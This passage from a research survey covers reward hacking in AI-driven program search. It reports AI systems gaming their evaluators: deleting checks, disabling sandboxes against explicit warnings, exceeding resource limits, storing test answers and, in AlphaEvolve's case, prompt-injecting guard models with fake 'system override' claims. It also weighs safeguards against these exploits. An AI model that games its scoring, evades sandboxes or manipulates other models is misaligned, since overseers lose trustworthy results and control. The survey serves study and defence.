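The two programs had the same false score, but their corrected scores differ by 41 points. Once a program keeps every token, the quality of its ranking no longer affects its score, so selection can't favor better rankings.

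The same deletion appeared in a longer run of 1,500 iterations. At iteration 1,073, the best program scored 90.7 with 83 percent of the cache discarded, close to the study's main rule. At iteration 1,264, a new program took the lead with 95.6, and it too kept the entire cache. This time the deleted ending was in code that comments marked as outside the editable section.

Those comments had no practical effect because OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not tell the model that any code was off limits, and the software applied edits outside the marked section. The exploit also displaced a good program, which the search did not keep. Poudel and colleagues reported the program from iteration 1,073 as the run's result and discarded the later program.

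An older case shows how a missing check on the output can produce an absurd score. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes a scaffold that uses GPT-4 to improve programs, including its own code. One test task was to infer a hidden rule about ten-bit strings from examples, some of them wrongly labelled. The evaluator counted the predictions that matched the correct answers and divided by the number of test strings.

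Some programs returned their predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the evaluator reported an accuracy of more than 1,000 percent. This can happen if the predictions form a column while the answers form a row, because Python's NumPy library then compares every prediction with every answer. With 30 test strings, it makes 900 comparisons. If half match, the evaluator divides 450 by 30 and reports 1,500 percent. The paper doesn't give a corrected score for these programs, but the starting scaffold normally reached about 61 percent with GPT-4.

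### Evaluators that use a language model

In two experiments, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve write programs that could query a language model. The evaluator in each experiment needed so many model calls that the team used very cheap models, and AlphaEvolve exploited those models' weaknesses.

The first experiment was a guessing game. A program earned 1,000 units for each hidden mathematical function it identified. It could spend 1 unit to see the function's value at a point, or 10 units to ask a simple question of an "oracle", a language model with access to the function. The game ended after five wrong guesses. Early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic.

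The team had told the oracle never to reveal the function, but certain phrasings made it do so by accident. For example, it once replied that deciding whether 1/(*x* + 6) is periodic was straightforward. From then on, the best programs differed mainly in how quickly they could get the oracle to reveal the function.

The team then restricted the oracle to answering "yes" or "no". The resulting programs still beat those without access to a language model, but they were less reliable than the team had hoped, partly because the oracle often gave wrong answers. The paper reports no scores for either version.

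The second experiment used a logic puzzle with three doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. The guards are an angel who always tells the truth, a devil who always lies, and a gatekeeper who tells the truth only about the prize behind Door A. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average amount won over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. Choosing a door at random would win $70 on average.

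Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should win $110 every time. The strategy was to ask a guard what he would answer if asked a certain question, a standard trick that makes liars reveal the truth. But the models playing the guards often made mistakes on such questions, so the correct strategy scored only $83. AlphaEvolve first tried to make the question clearer and then began to manipulate the guards.

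| Approach | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Correct logical question | $83 |
| Same question, reworded | $93–94 |
| Request for an "objective fact-check" | $96 |
| Request to answer as the angel would | $98 |
| Claim that a system error requires a truthful answer | $103 |
| Claim that a system override has suspended the guard's personality | $110 |

The evaluator gave the last question a perfect score of $110, but the question wouldn't solve the puzzle if the guards followed their rules. It asks whether the $110 is behind Door B, and two of the three guards lie about that door, so a "yes" would be wrong four times out of five. The evaluator also gave $83 to a strategy worth $110.

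### Tests that candidates can interfere with

An evaluator is also vulnerable if the candidate's code can affect the test. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment, for example, the agents wrote the log markers that the evaluator relied on. Speed tests are a common target because a program runs faster if it skips part of its work, and only a separate check for correct output can rule out that shortcut.

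Sakana AI ran into this problem in February 2025 with its AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for graphics chips. The company had announced that they ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Hackster reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that, after outsiders failed to confirm the gains, the company admitted the system had "found a memory exploit in the evaluation code". In a number of cases, the exploit let kernels avoid the correctness check.

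According to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a news article on the Kowatek blog, X users noticed the problem within days. One of them measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup. That is a single test rather than a corrected average, but it shows how far off the published figures could be. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found a subtle bug in the code and pointed out that Sakana AI had run its benchmark twice with very different results, which should have been a warning. The company's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, describes exploitable loopholes as a general problem of existing kernel benchmarks.

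Candidates can also gain an advantage by using more resources than the rules allow. The Self-Taught Optimizer limited how often a program could call the language model and the evaluator. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce these limits, most programs obeyed them at first. But programs that ignored them scored better, so the search selected those. GPT-4 also tended to drop the written limits when it revised the code, supposedly to simplify it, and at least one program tried to create a new connection to the model with higher limits. The resulting scores could be accurate, but they came from a larger budget than the task allowed.

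The same team measured how often a model disables a safeguard before any selection takes place. They ran generated code in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do, and asked for 10,000 independent improvements to the starting scaffold. The code appeared to bypass the sandbox in 0.42 percent of GPT-4's proposals and 0.12 percent of GPT-3.5's. In a second version of the test, the line that switched on the sandbox carried the warning "DO NOT CHANGE". The rates rose to 0.46 and 0.17 percent, but the increases were not statistically significant.

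The team detected these cases by searching the code for two strings, so the count may include harmless uses and miss other methods. If the 0.42 percent rate is roughly right, a search with 80 independent proposals would have a 29 percent chance of producing at least one such program.

### Accidents and deliberate exploits

As in the hallucination experiment, a score can't show whether the proposer wrote a loophole by mistake or on purpose, but the prompt and the model's notes sometimes can.

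The exploit in the triangle problem seems to have arisen by accident and then been kept by selection. Georgiev and colleagues made the task harder by withholding the problem from AlphaEvolve and asking only for 100 lists of numbers. The model therefore had little information that could reveal that its score was impossible or that the straight lines were wrong.

The missing ending in the KV-cache programs was probably an accident as well. Deleting just five characters causes it, and the model in the longer run worked without a reasoning step. The prompt had not told the model to leave any code alone. In the same run, the model also cut a protected data structure from 22 fields to 5, and the paper doesn't describe that change as an exploit. The deletion appeared in three separate runs, so this model was fairly likely to make it, but a common programming mistake would also recur.

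GPT-4's sandbox edits are harder to classify. Some went against the explicit warning, so the model may have known it was breaking a rule. In its comments, the model gave efficiency or something similar as the reason, and Zelikman and colleagues found no mention of a malicious purpose. They also point out that "intent" is not well defined for a language model.

The logic puzzle provides the strongest evidence of a deliberate exploit. AlphaEvolve wrote in its notes that the cheap guard model was the main obstacle, and proposed to "attack the framework of the simulation itself" through prompt injection (text that overrides another language model's instructions). It did this only after its correct strategy had scored poorly and honest rewording had not fully solved the problem. A more reliable evaluator would have given the first correct strategy full marks, leaving nothing to gain from manipulation.

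A loophole can also be found by accident and exploited deliberately later. In the guessing game, an early program may have asked an ordinary question and happened to get the function's formula in reply. The proposer could then have refined the question's phrasing in later generations. The paper doesn't include the model's notes from that experiment, so it is unclear whether this happened.

### Why the known cases are incomplete

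These are only the cases that someone noticed and chose to publish. An accuracy above 1,000 percent or a result better than a proven optimum is easy to spot, but a smaller exploit may look like ordinary progress. The KV-cache study's main rule scored 84.6 when it kept 12 percent of the cache and about 91 when it kept 17 percent. Before the team added a check on the number of tokens, a program could have gained more than 6 points by keeping 17 percent, without reaching a suspicious score.

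*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. Leading models could hack 323 of them, or 16 percent, when given only the task description. Because the audit was designed to find weaknesses, this figure doesn't show how often an evolutionary search would exploit a task. But agent search often uses benchmarks as its evaluators, so similar loopholes could affect its results.

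Estimating how often hacking occurs requires checking ordinary runs as well as suspicious ones. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) checks both in thousands of runs that optimize GPU kernels and algorithms, using three leading models and five agent designs. It also tests the code on held-out tasks, which can reveal a false gain even when the visible score looks plausible.

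## Does more search lead to more hacking?

More search gives a system more chances to find a loophole, and in several experiments the gap between measured and real performance widened as runs went on. But budget is only one cause. Some searches of several hundred steps produced no false gains, while one strong model gamed a circle-packing evaluator in 8 to 17 percent of its candidates.

### How luck grows with the budget

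A long search inflates the top score even if the evaluator has no loophole. Suppose a search produces 80 equally good agents, each with a 50 percent chance of solving each of 60 tasks. The standard error of one agent's score, which is its typical distance from 50 percent, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 80 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.43 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring agent will score about 66 percent and look 16 points better than it is. With 200 tasks, the standard error is 3.5 points and the top-scoring agent looks about 9 points better than it is.

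The table repeats the calculation for a larger search and a larger test.

| Equally good candidates | 60 tasks | 200 tasks | 5,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16 points | 9 points | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 21 points | 11 points | 2.3 points |

Testing more than 12 times as many candidates on 60 tasks adds only 5 points to the score through luck. The number of tasks matters much more. These figures are a worst case, because they treat every task as a coin flip. An agent that always solves the easy tasks and never the hard ones gets nearly the same score every time.

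The Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench was about this size. Its best agent scored 30 points higher than the starting agent, so luck alone can't explain the gain.

A search can also adapt to the quirks of its test items over many rounds of feedback. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, calculate a limit on this effect for a search whose only feedback is whether each new model beats the best one so far. If the seventh improvement comes within 50 attempts, there are about 14 million possible sequences of yes-or-no answers, so the search could have arrived at no more than that many different models. With 5,000 test items, the measured accuracy of the seventh model is then within 4.7 points of its true accuracy, with 95 percent confidence, compared with 2.4 points for the first model. The same formula gives a margin of 43 points for 60 items, which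 is too wide to rule out substantial overfitting.

This limit covers luck and overfitting but not loopholes.

### How one loophole can take over a search

Once one candidate exploits a loophole, parent selection can spread the exploit through the population, because the exploit is part of the code and children can inherit it. A high score that came from luck does not spread this way, because each child's score is a new random draw.

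This could happen quickly in Vesper, the system in which a coding agent writes each candidate. Ishibashi and colleagues divided its archive into five islands of up to five programs each. Vesper draws the parent from the top fifth of the scores 70 percent of the time, and in an island of five programs, the top fifth is a single program. A hack with an enormous score would therefore be the parent of about 70 percent of that island's new candidates. Vesper also copies top programs to neighbouring islands every 50 candidates, so the hack could reach all five islands after two rounds of copying.

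A false score can also stop a search from making progress. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at Meta that develop machine-learning models and, in one version, calculate their own validation scores. Bugs in the scoring code sometimes produced a perfect score regardless of the data. No later candidate could beat that score, so the run made no further progress.

However, more selection does not always lead to more hacking. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an evaluator that overrates every candidate by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so a longer search does no harm. The danger comes from errors that favour particular programs, and the amount of search needed to reach those programs varies. Wahi cites a production system in which a language model judged whether another model had given the right reasons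 for the defects it reported. One prompt change that imitated the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the precision of the defect reports stayed the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine's exploit took two edits, whereas the exploit in the longest KV-cache run took the lead only at iteration 1,264.

### What happened with more steps in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how the gap between visible and held-out test results changes during a search. It has 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser with about 1,500 lines of code to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. The held-out tests check whether the features work together. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping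 rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query.

The measure of hacking is a program's pass rate on the visible tests minus its pass rate on the held-out tests. The specification requires everything the held-out tests check, so a correct program scores zero.

The team combined three coding agents with three search strategies. AIDE grows a tree of programs and usually extends the one with the best visible score. Linear repeatedly revises a single program and returns the last version. Autoresearch also revises a single program but keeps the best version so far. The experiments took about 2,000 runs and cost $38,904.

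The gap persisted with more steps. For OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, the typical gap started small and grew in later steps. The 90th percentile, the threshold for the worst tenth of gaps, stayed high throughout and often rose. The typical gap grew late in the search under AIDE and Linear but stayed flatter under Autoresearch.

No strategy was always the safest. Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points with all three strategies. Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode, an open-source agent that ran on several other models, had its largest with AIDE. The authors work at Weco AI, which makes AIDE, so they had an interest in this comparison. However, the results do not consistently favour their product.

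AIDE also produced the study's most extreme case. The task was to write a C compiler, and at one point Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. Later, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The new program looked up each visible test program and returned the stored result. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and AIDE selected it because of its higher visible score. If the search had stopped earlier, it would have returned a much better program.

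Exploits like this one account for a minority of the gap. When Zhao and colleagues classified the programs, they found few deliberate exploits and many more failures to make features work together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the held-out ones because its separate parts could not share information about joined tables. That 65-point difference counts toward the measured gap, even though it comes from a failure to generalize rather than an exploit.

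A compiler that was never optimized on SpecBench gives an idea of how large the gap between visible and held-out scores can be without hacking. Claude wrote it under human supervision, using a different set of tests. It passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The held-out score was lower mainly because the compiler accepted many invalid programs. The median gap for the AIDE runs on the same task was 55 points.

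The measure can also rise because a program improves. A program that passes no tests has a gap of zero, while the genuine compiler, which was clearly better, had a gap of 10 points. Part of the growth over a run may therefore reflect progress on the visible tests that has not yet carried over to the harder ones.

### Larger programs and weaker tests

The gap also grew with task size. At the 90th percentile, it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks with more than 25,000. Program length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

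Task length does not measure how much the agent searched. Longer tasks also had thinner test coverage. The short tasks had an average of 53 visible tests for about 5,100 lines of code, or about ten per 1,000 lines. The long tasks had 54 tests for about 45,600 lines, or just over one per 1,000. The trend may therefore reflect thinner test coverage more than longer search.

An earlier version of the study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, measures the effect of budget more clearly. Zhao and colleagues ran AIDE-style tree searches of 100 steps on 43 tasks that involved speeding up GPU code. The search scored each piece of code only on how fast it ran by itself, while the real test was whether it sped up the training of a whole model. The share of tasks that improved on the search's score exceeded the share that improved on the real test by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps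 and by 57.8 points after 100.

That is a large increase for a tenfold budget, but this measure also includes honest failures. Code can be genuinely faster and still make no difference to training if it accounts for little of the total time. The team counted such code as hacking, just like code that skipped part of the work.

### Private tests in programming contests

In EvoTrace, Pelleriti and colleagues studied 30 runs on programming-contest problems, each with the same budget of 100 iterations. They used private tests to compare each run's first program with the one that had the best public score. In nine runs, the public score rose while the private result fell. In nine others, both improved, and in the remaining 12, the private result did not change.

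The paper reports that two systems overfitted on at least 30 percent of their problems, but its detailed figures show three: EvoX on three of eight, OpenEvolve on three of nine and ShinkaEvolve on two of six. The fourth system, GEPA, overfitted on one of seven. Three of the nine overfitted runs lost between 489 and 1,995 rating points. The other six lost 69 points or fewer, and some of those losses may be noise.

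The problem predicted overfitting better than the system did. On one problem, three of the four systems lost private points. Every run had the same number of iterations, so the data can't show whether a longer search would have overfitted more.

### Longer runs by machine-learning agents

MLE-bench tests agents on past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent trains models, compares them on validation data and submits one for a hidden test. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Toledo and colleagues, who found that the share of attempts that won a medal would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if agents had chosen their submissions by test score instead of validation score. Toledo and colleagues also reported that results got worse in long runs, which they attributed to overfitting.

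Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the evaluator while keeping the search system and time limits the same. In one version, agents divided the data themselves and reported their own scores. In the other, a separate program scored every candidate on the same hidden data, and a second hidden set determined the final choice. The table shows the average rank among human competitors, where 100 is best.

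| Evaluator | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden data | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With self-reported scores, performance fell by half a point over two more days of search. This drop is much smaller than the standard error of about four points, so these averages show stagnation rather than a decline. Performance kept improving with the hidden evaluator.

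The team also compared two ways of choosing the final program in the hidden version. Choosing by the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing by data the search had never used. If the agents had overfitted to the search data, the first method should have become worse over time. The team concludes that the earlier decline came from inconsistent scoring, such as lucky data splits, rather than memorization. But the new evaluator changed several things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of luck from that of agents gaming their own scores.

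Bertran and colleagues found no overfitting in a similar setting. Agents running on Claude Opus developed models on eight datasets for tasks including image classification and language modelling, in runs of up to several hundred iterations. The agents saw only each model's validation score. Throughout the runs, scores on held-out data stayed close to the validation scores.

The team then gave the agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize validation performance "at all costs". On some tasks they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the held-out result, often because the agents had trained their models on the validation examples. Agents running the same model could therefore search for a long time without overfitting, or overfit badly, depending on their instructions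 and their access to the validation examples.

Agent scaffolds can also improve on tasks the search never sees. In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve a simple scaffold using 160 visible tasks, then tested the final version on 448 held-out tasks. All nine raised the held-out score, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised it from 29.7 to 46.3. But the models tended to find a good design early and then make it worse in later rounds. Each run was judged by its last version instead of its best, so a longer search could lower the result without any hacking.

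### Do stronger models hack more?

Ishibashi and colleagues found more hacking with a stronger proposer. They ran Vesper on the circle-packing problem with two OpenAI models, the expensive gpt-5.2-codex and the cheaper gpt-5.1-codex-mini. In half of the conditions, the agents could query a database of earlier attempts.

In half of the conditions, a separate agent read each candidate's code after scoring and decided whether it solved the problem or exploited the evaluator. Vesper barred candidates flagged as exploits from becoming parents. In the other half, the team afterwards discarded every score above 3, since the best known packings score about 2.636. The counts in the table are averages over two runs, and the scores are the best from either run.

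| Model | Database | Hack check | Candidates | Flagged as hacks | Highest score accepted by Vesper | Highest valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | yes | yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63110 |
| Stronger | no | yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | yes | no | 742 | – | over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | no | no | 452 | – | over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| Weaker | yes | yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.61232 |
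| Weaker | no | yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| Weaker | yes | no | 90 | – | 2.63598 | 2.63598 |
| Weaker | no | no | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

The weaker model had no hacks, and the fact that it wrote far fewer candidates doesn't explain why. If each candidate had independently had a 7.8 percent chance of being a hack, a run of 101 candidates would have had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing none. The weaker model was also the hack detector in every condition, so it could have missed tricks in its own code. But none of its scores in the unchecked runs exceeded the best known packings, which is some evidence against this.

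The stronger model may have hacked more because it ran out of legitimate ways to improve its score. One of its runs matched AlphaEvolve's result after only 3.9 million of its 40 million tokens. For the remaining 90 percent of the budget, little except a hack could have raised the score much further. The weaker model approached that level only near the end of its budget. On a harder problem, the stronger model might have kept finding real improvements for longer.

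The unchecked runs still found valid packings as good as the best in the checked runs, even though their archives contained hacked scores above ten billion. The hacks may have appeared late, or other islands may have kept searching for valid packings. Ishibashi and colleagues write that the stronger model did better with hack detection, but its final scores with detection were at best equal to those without it. The study can't establish that stronger models generally hack more, because it covered only one task with two runs per condition.

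In SpecBench, by contrast, stronger models (measured by MMLU, a general knowledge test) had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out test results. Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests, but the stronger ones passed more of the held-out tests.

Vesper's detector counts candidates that exploit the evaluator, including those that never become the final result, whereas SpecBench measures how much worse the program does on held-out tests, whatever the reason. A weak model that writes no exploits but fails to build a working database has a large gap in SpecBench and would have no hacks by Vesper's count. A strong model can therefore have a smaller gap and still write more exploits.

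*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science and mathematics questions, found that when models failed to solve a question properly, the weaker ones took shortcuts more often. The correlation between accuracy and shortcut rate was −0.86. But stronger models' shortcuts more often produced answers that the grader accepted. Strong models may need shortcuts less often but use them more successfully.

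Some exploits do require a proposer with considerable programming skill. For example, one AlphaEvolve user quoted in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reported that the system had created its own list type and redefined "length" for it.

The ranking of models can also change with the task. In the earlier version of SpecBench, Claude Opus 4.5 had a higher rate of false gains than GPT-5.1-Codex on code for graphics chips (84.0 versus 70.5 percent) but a lower rate on programming-contest problems (33.3 versus 55.7 percent). The contest comparison covered only ten problems.

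### Budget, proposer and evaluator as causes

The proposer and the evaluator together determine how likely each candidate is to contain a working exploit, and the budget determines how many candidates the search tries. A larger budget therefore matters most when exploits are rare. At the 7.8 percent rate from Vesper, even ten independent candidates have a 56 percent chance of including at least one exploit, so cutting the budget would offer little protection. A longer search does not create a loophole if the evaluator has none that the proposer can reach.

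Making a loophole harder to reach can greatly reduce hacking even when the proposer stays the same. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played the word game Wordle on a computer that also held a file with the solution. The researchers tested six levels of difficulty in reaching the file, from openly accessible to encrypted and buried among many folders. The average rate of hacking fell with each increase in difficulty. Two of the five models hacked every game at the easiest level and none at the others.

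Better tests help more on some tasks than on others. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, as the held-out tests do. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. The agents could see from the extra tests what was missing, but some of the programs were still too difficult for them to write.

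## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

Checking that every candidate's output is valid before scoring it takes fewer resources than most other effective safeguards. Limiting what the proposer may edit also closes some loopholes. Extra tests of the finalists correct for lucky scores but don't close loopholes. Few teams have run the same search with and without a safeguard, so most of the evidence comes from exploits that stopped working after someone fixed the loophole they used.

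### Restricting what the proposer can edit

A system can let the proposer rewrite a whole file or accept only small search-and-replace edits. A rewrite can drop anything in the file, including the code that enforces the rules of the task. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied three open-source search systems to ten problems in computer systems research and observed that whole-file rewrites made objective hacking more frequent and more subtle.

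One of their tasks, Prism, is to assign language models to graphics chips. When it could rewrite the whole file, the proposer deleted the variable that held the chips' memory limit. The new program caught the error and kept running, so the limit no longer applied. In another task, Cloudcast, a program plans how to copy data between cloud regions at the lowest cost. The proposer was supposed to improve only the function that chooses routes, but a rewrite left out some of the data and cut the reported cost by 90 percent.

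The paper doesn't report how many hacks occurred with each kind of edit, so the size of the effect is unknown. Edit limits also can't help when the loophole lies in the code the search is meant to change. One task was to spread the parts of a model, called experts, evenly across chips. One program balanced the load by giving zero weight to 97 percent of the experts. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

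An edit limit works only if the software enforces it. Cheng and colleagues argue that allowing only small edits would have protected Prism's memory limit, because the memory limit can sit outside the editable section. But OpenEvolve did not enforce the edit limit in the KV-cache searches by Poudel and colleagues. Poudel and colleagues propose a patch of about ten lines that rejects any edit outside the editable section, and a sentence in the prompt stating the rule.

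The main drawback of restricting edits is less variety among candidates. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits and allowing rewrites only when the search needs programs with a different structure. A narrow editable section doesn't necessarily lower the score, though. When Poudel and colleagues reduced the editable section to the scoring formula, a run of 500 iterations reached 90.1, compared with 73.4 for an earlier run of the same length. The new version also showed the model more of the useful signals, which probably explains much of the gain.

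### Overriding settings at run time

Another approach lets the proposer change any part of the code but overwrites the critical settings when the program runs. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) uses this approach for the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed error level as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. A program could cheat by testing itself on easier text or by redefining the error. The evaluator therefore inserts its own training data, validation data and validation text length, and replaces the program's error calculation with the standard one.

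With these overrides in place, the search still made a real improvement, cutting the best training time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds in a run of about 900 programs. But the overrides also prevent the search from discovering a better way to calculate the error during training, a trade-off that Jin and colleagues accept. They did not run the search without the overrides, so we don't know how many exploits the overrides prevented.

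Overrides protect the inputs to a test but can't fix a flawed scoring formula. This system ranked programs by multiplying the average time per training step by the final error. A program that halved the time but raised the error from 3.28 to 5 would get a better score, even though it would fail the contest's requirement of 3.28. The team had to apply that requirement separately when choosing the best programs.

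### Checking the output

Poudel and colleagues added three output invariants after a missing length check let programs keep the whole cache. A program must return exactly as many positions as the budget allows, must not repeat any, and must stay within the length of the text. The evaluator checks these conditions at every stage and rejects programs that violate them before scoring. If it only subtracted points for a violation, a large enough gain elsewhere could offset the penalty.

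Such checks take almost no computing time, but someone has to think of the right conditions. Oved and colleagues examined how often a run's best program had failed to do the task. They had 120 runs per task but could not re-run the best programs from seven of the Cloudcast runs.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs with such a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Prism | a program that served 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
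| Transaction scheduling | a schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | a plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | a plan with a false price | 2 of 113 |
| Circle packing | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn problem | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The evaluators for the two mathematical problems validate the output themselves, and none of the winners on those problems were invalid. The tasks differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. For Prism, the team also checked the share of requests served, which kept all 22 false winners out of the results.

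A few exploits can distort a whole study. In transaction scheduling, one exploit made the AdaEvolve system look 5.06 times as good as independent sampling. Removing the exploit reduced the ratio to 1.02. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit.

Oved and colleagues found these cases by running programs again and counting the transactions. They went through each run in order and repeated only the programs that would have beaten the best valid one so far, which took about six repeats per run instead of 200. They would not have needed any repeats if the evaluator had stored the number of transactions placed.

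Cloudcast's simulator calculated the price from network data that the program itself had submitted, so rerunning the program reproduced the false price instead of exposing it. To catch the error, the team had to compare the submitted network with the real one. The Darwin Gödel Machine's log markers had a similar weakness.

### Exact arithmetic and formal proof

Some mathematical tasks can be checked exactly, without rounding errors. *RadonBench* (2026) uses an AlphaEvolve-style search to find sets of points with certain geometric properties. The proposer can change only four functions, and every point must have whole-number coordinates. The evaluator confirms that the points are distinct, recalculates each score itself, and never combines the best figures from different point sets into one score. Exact checks can slow a search, as they did for ShinkaEvolve in circle packing.

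Requiring a formal proof is stricter still. Lean is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) reports a ShinkaEvolve run meant to improve a bound in complex analysis using Lean proofs. None of the 103 programs proved a better bound; 88 proved the same bound as the starting program, and 15 failed. The proposer made only cosmetic edits. A strict evaluator may give a search too few partial successes to build on, but the study did not test a looser one for comparison.

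Formal proofs also need protection from tampering, because a valid proof is worthless if it assumes its own conclusion. In the study's other experiments, the team checked that the protected Lean files were byte-for-byte unchanged and searched for assumptions that resembled the conclusion. Some proofs also relied on numerical calculations, which needed separate checks.

Searching with an ordinary evaluator and proving only the final result can take fewer resources. Georgiev and colleagues did this for the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a finite grid that contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, and Google's Deep Think system proved it correct and derived a formula for its size. Another system, AlphaProof, then translated the proof into Lean. This approach works only if the result can be stated as a theorem, which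 rules out most agent designs.

### Google's advice for AlphaEvolve

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve customers, names three risks and suggests a remedy for each. It gives no measurements, so it offers the developer's advice rather than evidence that the remedies work.

| Risk | What may happen | Google's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy reward hacking | The search raises one part of a combined score and ignores the others | Give that part less weight, which may take two or three trial runs |
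| Ignored penalties | Breaking a rule gains more points than the penalty costs | Raise the penalty substantially and state in the prompt that violations are invalid |
| Exploiting the evaluator | Rounding errors or leaked test data produce a false score | Use fixed random seeds and test the winners on held-out data |

The guide also recommends five general checks:

- Search the code for forbidden functions, such as those that access the operating system or run text as code, and reject any program that uses them.
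- Confirm that the code outside the editable section has not changed.
- Run the evolved function twice on the same input and require the same output.
- Look for suspiciously fast finishes, because a program that takes only microseconds has probably stored the answer.
- Keep the scoring code in a separate file that the model can't see.

The courier program F from the first section could pass all five safeguards. It works without forbidden functions or changes to the outer code, and it can return the same route every time at a normal speed. The proposer doesn't need access to the scoring code, because a program that leaves out distant addresses can appear by chance and be kept for its score. Only a check that all twenty addresses are on the route would stop it. The hidden checker in the Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment also failed to prevent an exploit.

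Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, such as 0.8 for a program that passes four of five tests, because rejecting it outright gives the search nothing to build on. It suggests enforcing even hard limits with penalties that shrink as a program gets closer to meeting them. But these gradual penalties create the risk that the other guide warns about. If breaking a limit adds 10 points and the penalty is 4, the search will favor programs that break it. Tripling the penalty removes the incentive, unless a later candidate gains more than 12 points by breaking the limit. A safer design would use partial credit to guide the search and still require the final program to pass every test.

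### Review by a second agent

A second model can read a candidate's code and catch tricks that no fixed rule covers. In Vesper, the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates from the same number of tokens when this review was used, and the best valid score did not improve. Review might be more useful on an open problem, where Ishibashi and colleagues could not have discarded impossible scores afterwards.

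*EvilGenie* (2025) gives agents programming problems they can cheat on and compares three ways to detect the cheating: model judges, held-out tests and a detector for edited test files. It also uses human review. It concludes that the choice of method depends on whether the aim is to prevent errors caused by hacking or to find every case. In an evolutionary search, a false alarm discards a good program, and a missed exploit can become a parent of later programs.

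### Held-out tests and limited feedback

A held-out test can reveal that a program has adapted to the tasks used in the search. *Harmony Harness* (2026) evolved scaffolds for coding agents that had to write working code and block known security exploits. One scaffold got a perfect score on the 30 search tasks, up from 46.7 for the original, which the study classifies as reward hacking. When the team ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on such tasks, it repeatedly produced agents with hard-coded assumptions about the search tasks. One agent treated every fault as the same kind of memory error in the same text-decoding code.

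The study therefore measures security on tasks outside the set that the search optimizes. This costs extra test tasks and evaluations.

Limiting the feedback can also reduce overfitting. Cheng and colleagues compared three levels of feedback detail in a search for programs that schedule jobs on cheap cloud computers, which can become unavailable at any time. The programs cut costs by 7.7 percent when the search received only the total cost, by 13.0 percent when it also received the five worst scenarios, and by 10.2 percent when it received a full breakdown. The team attributes the smaller savings with the full breakdown to overfitting.

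### Testing the finalists again

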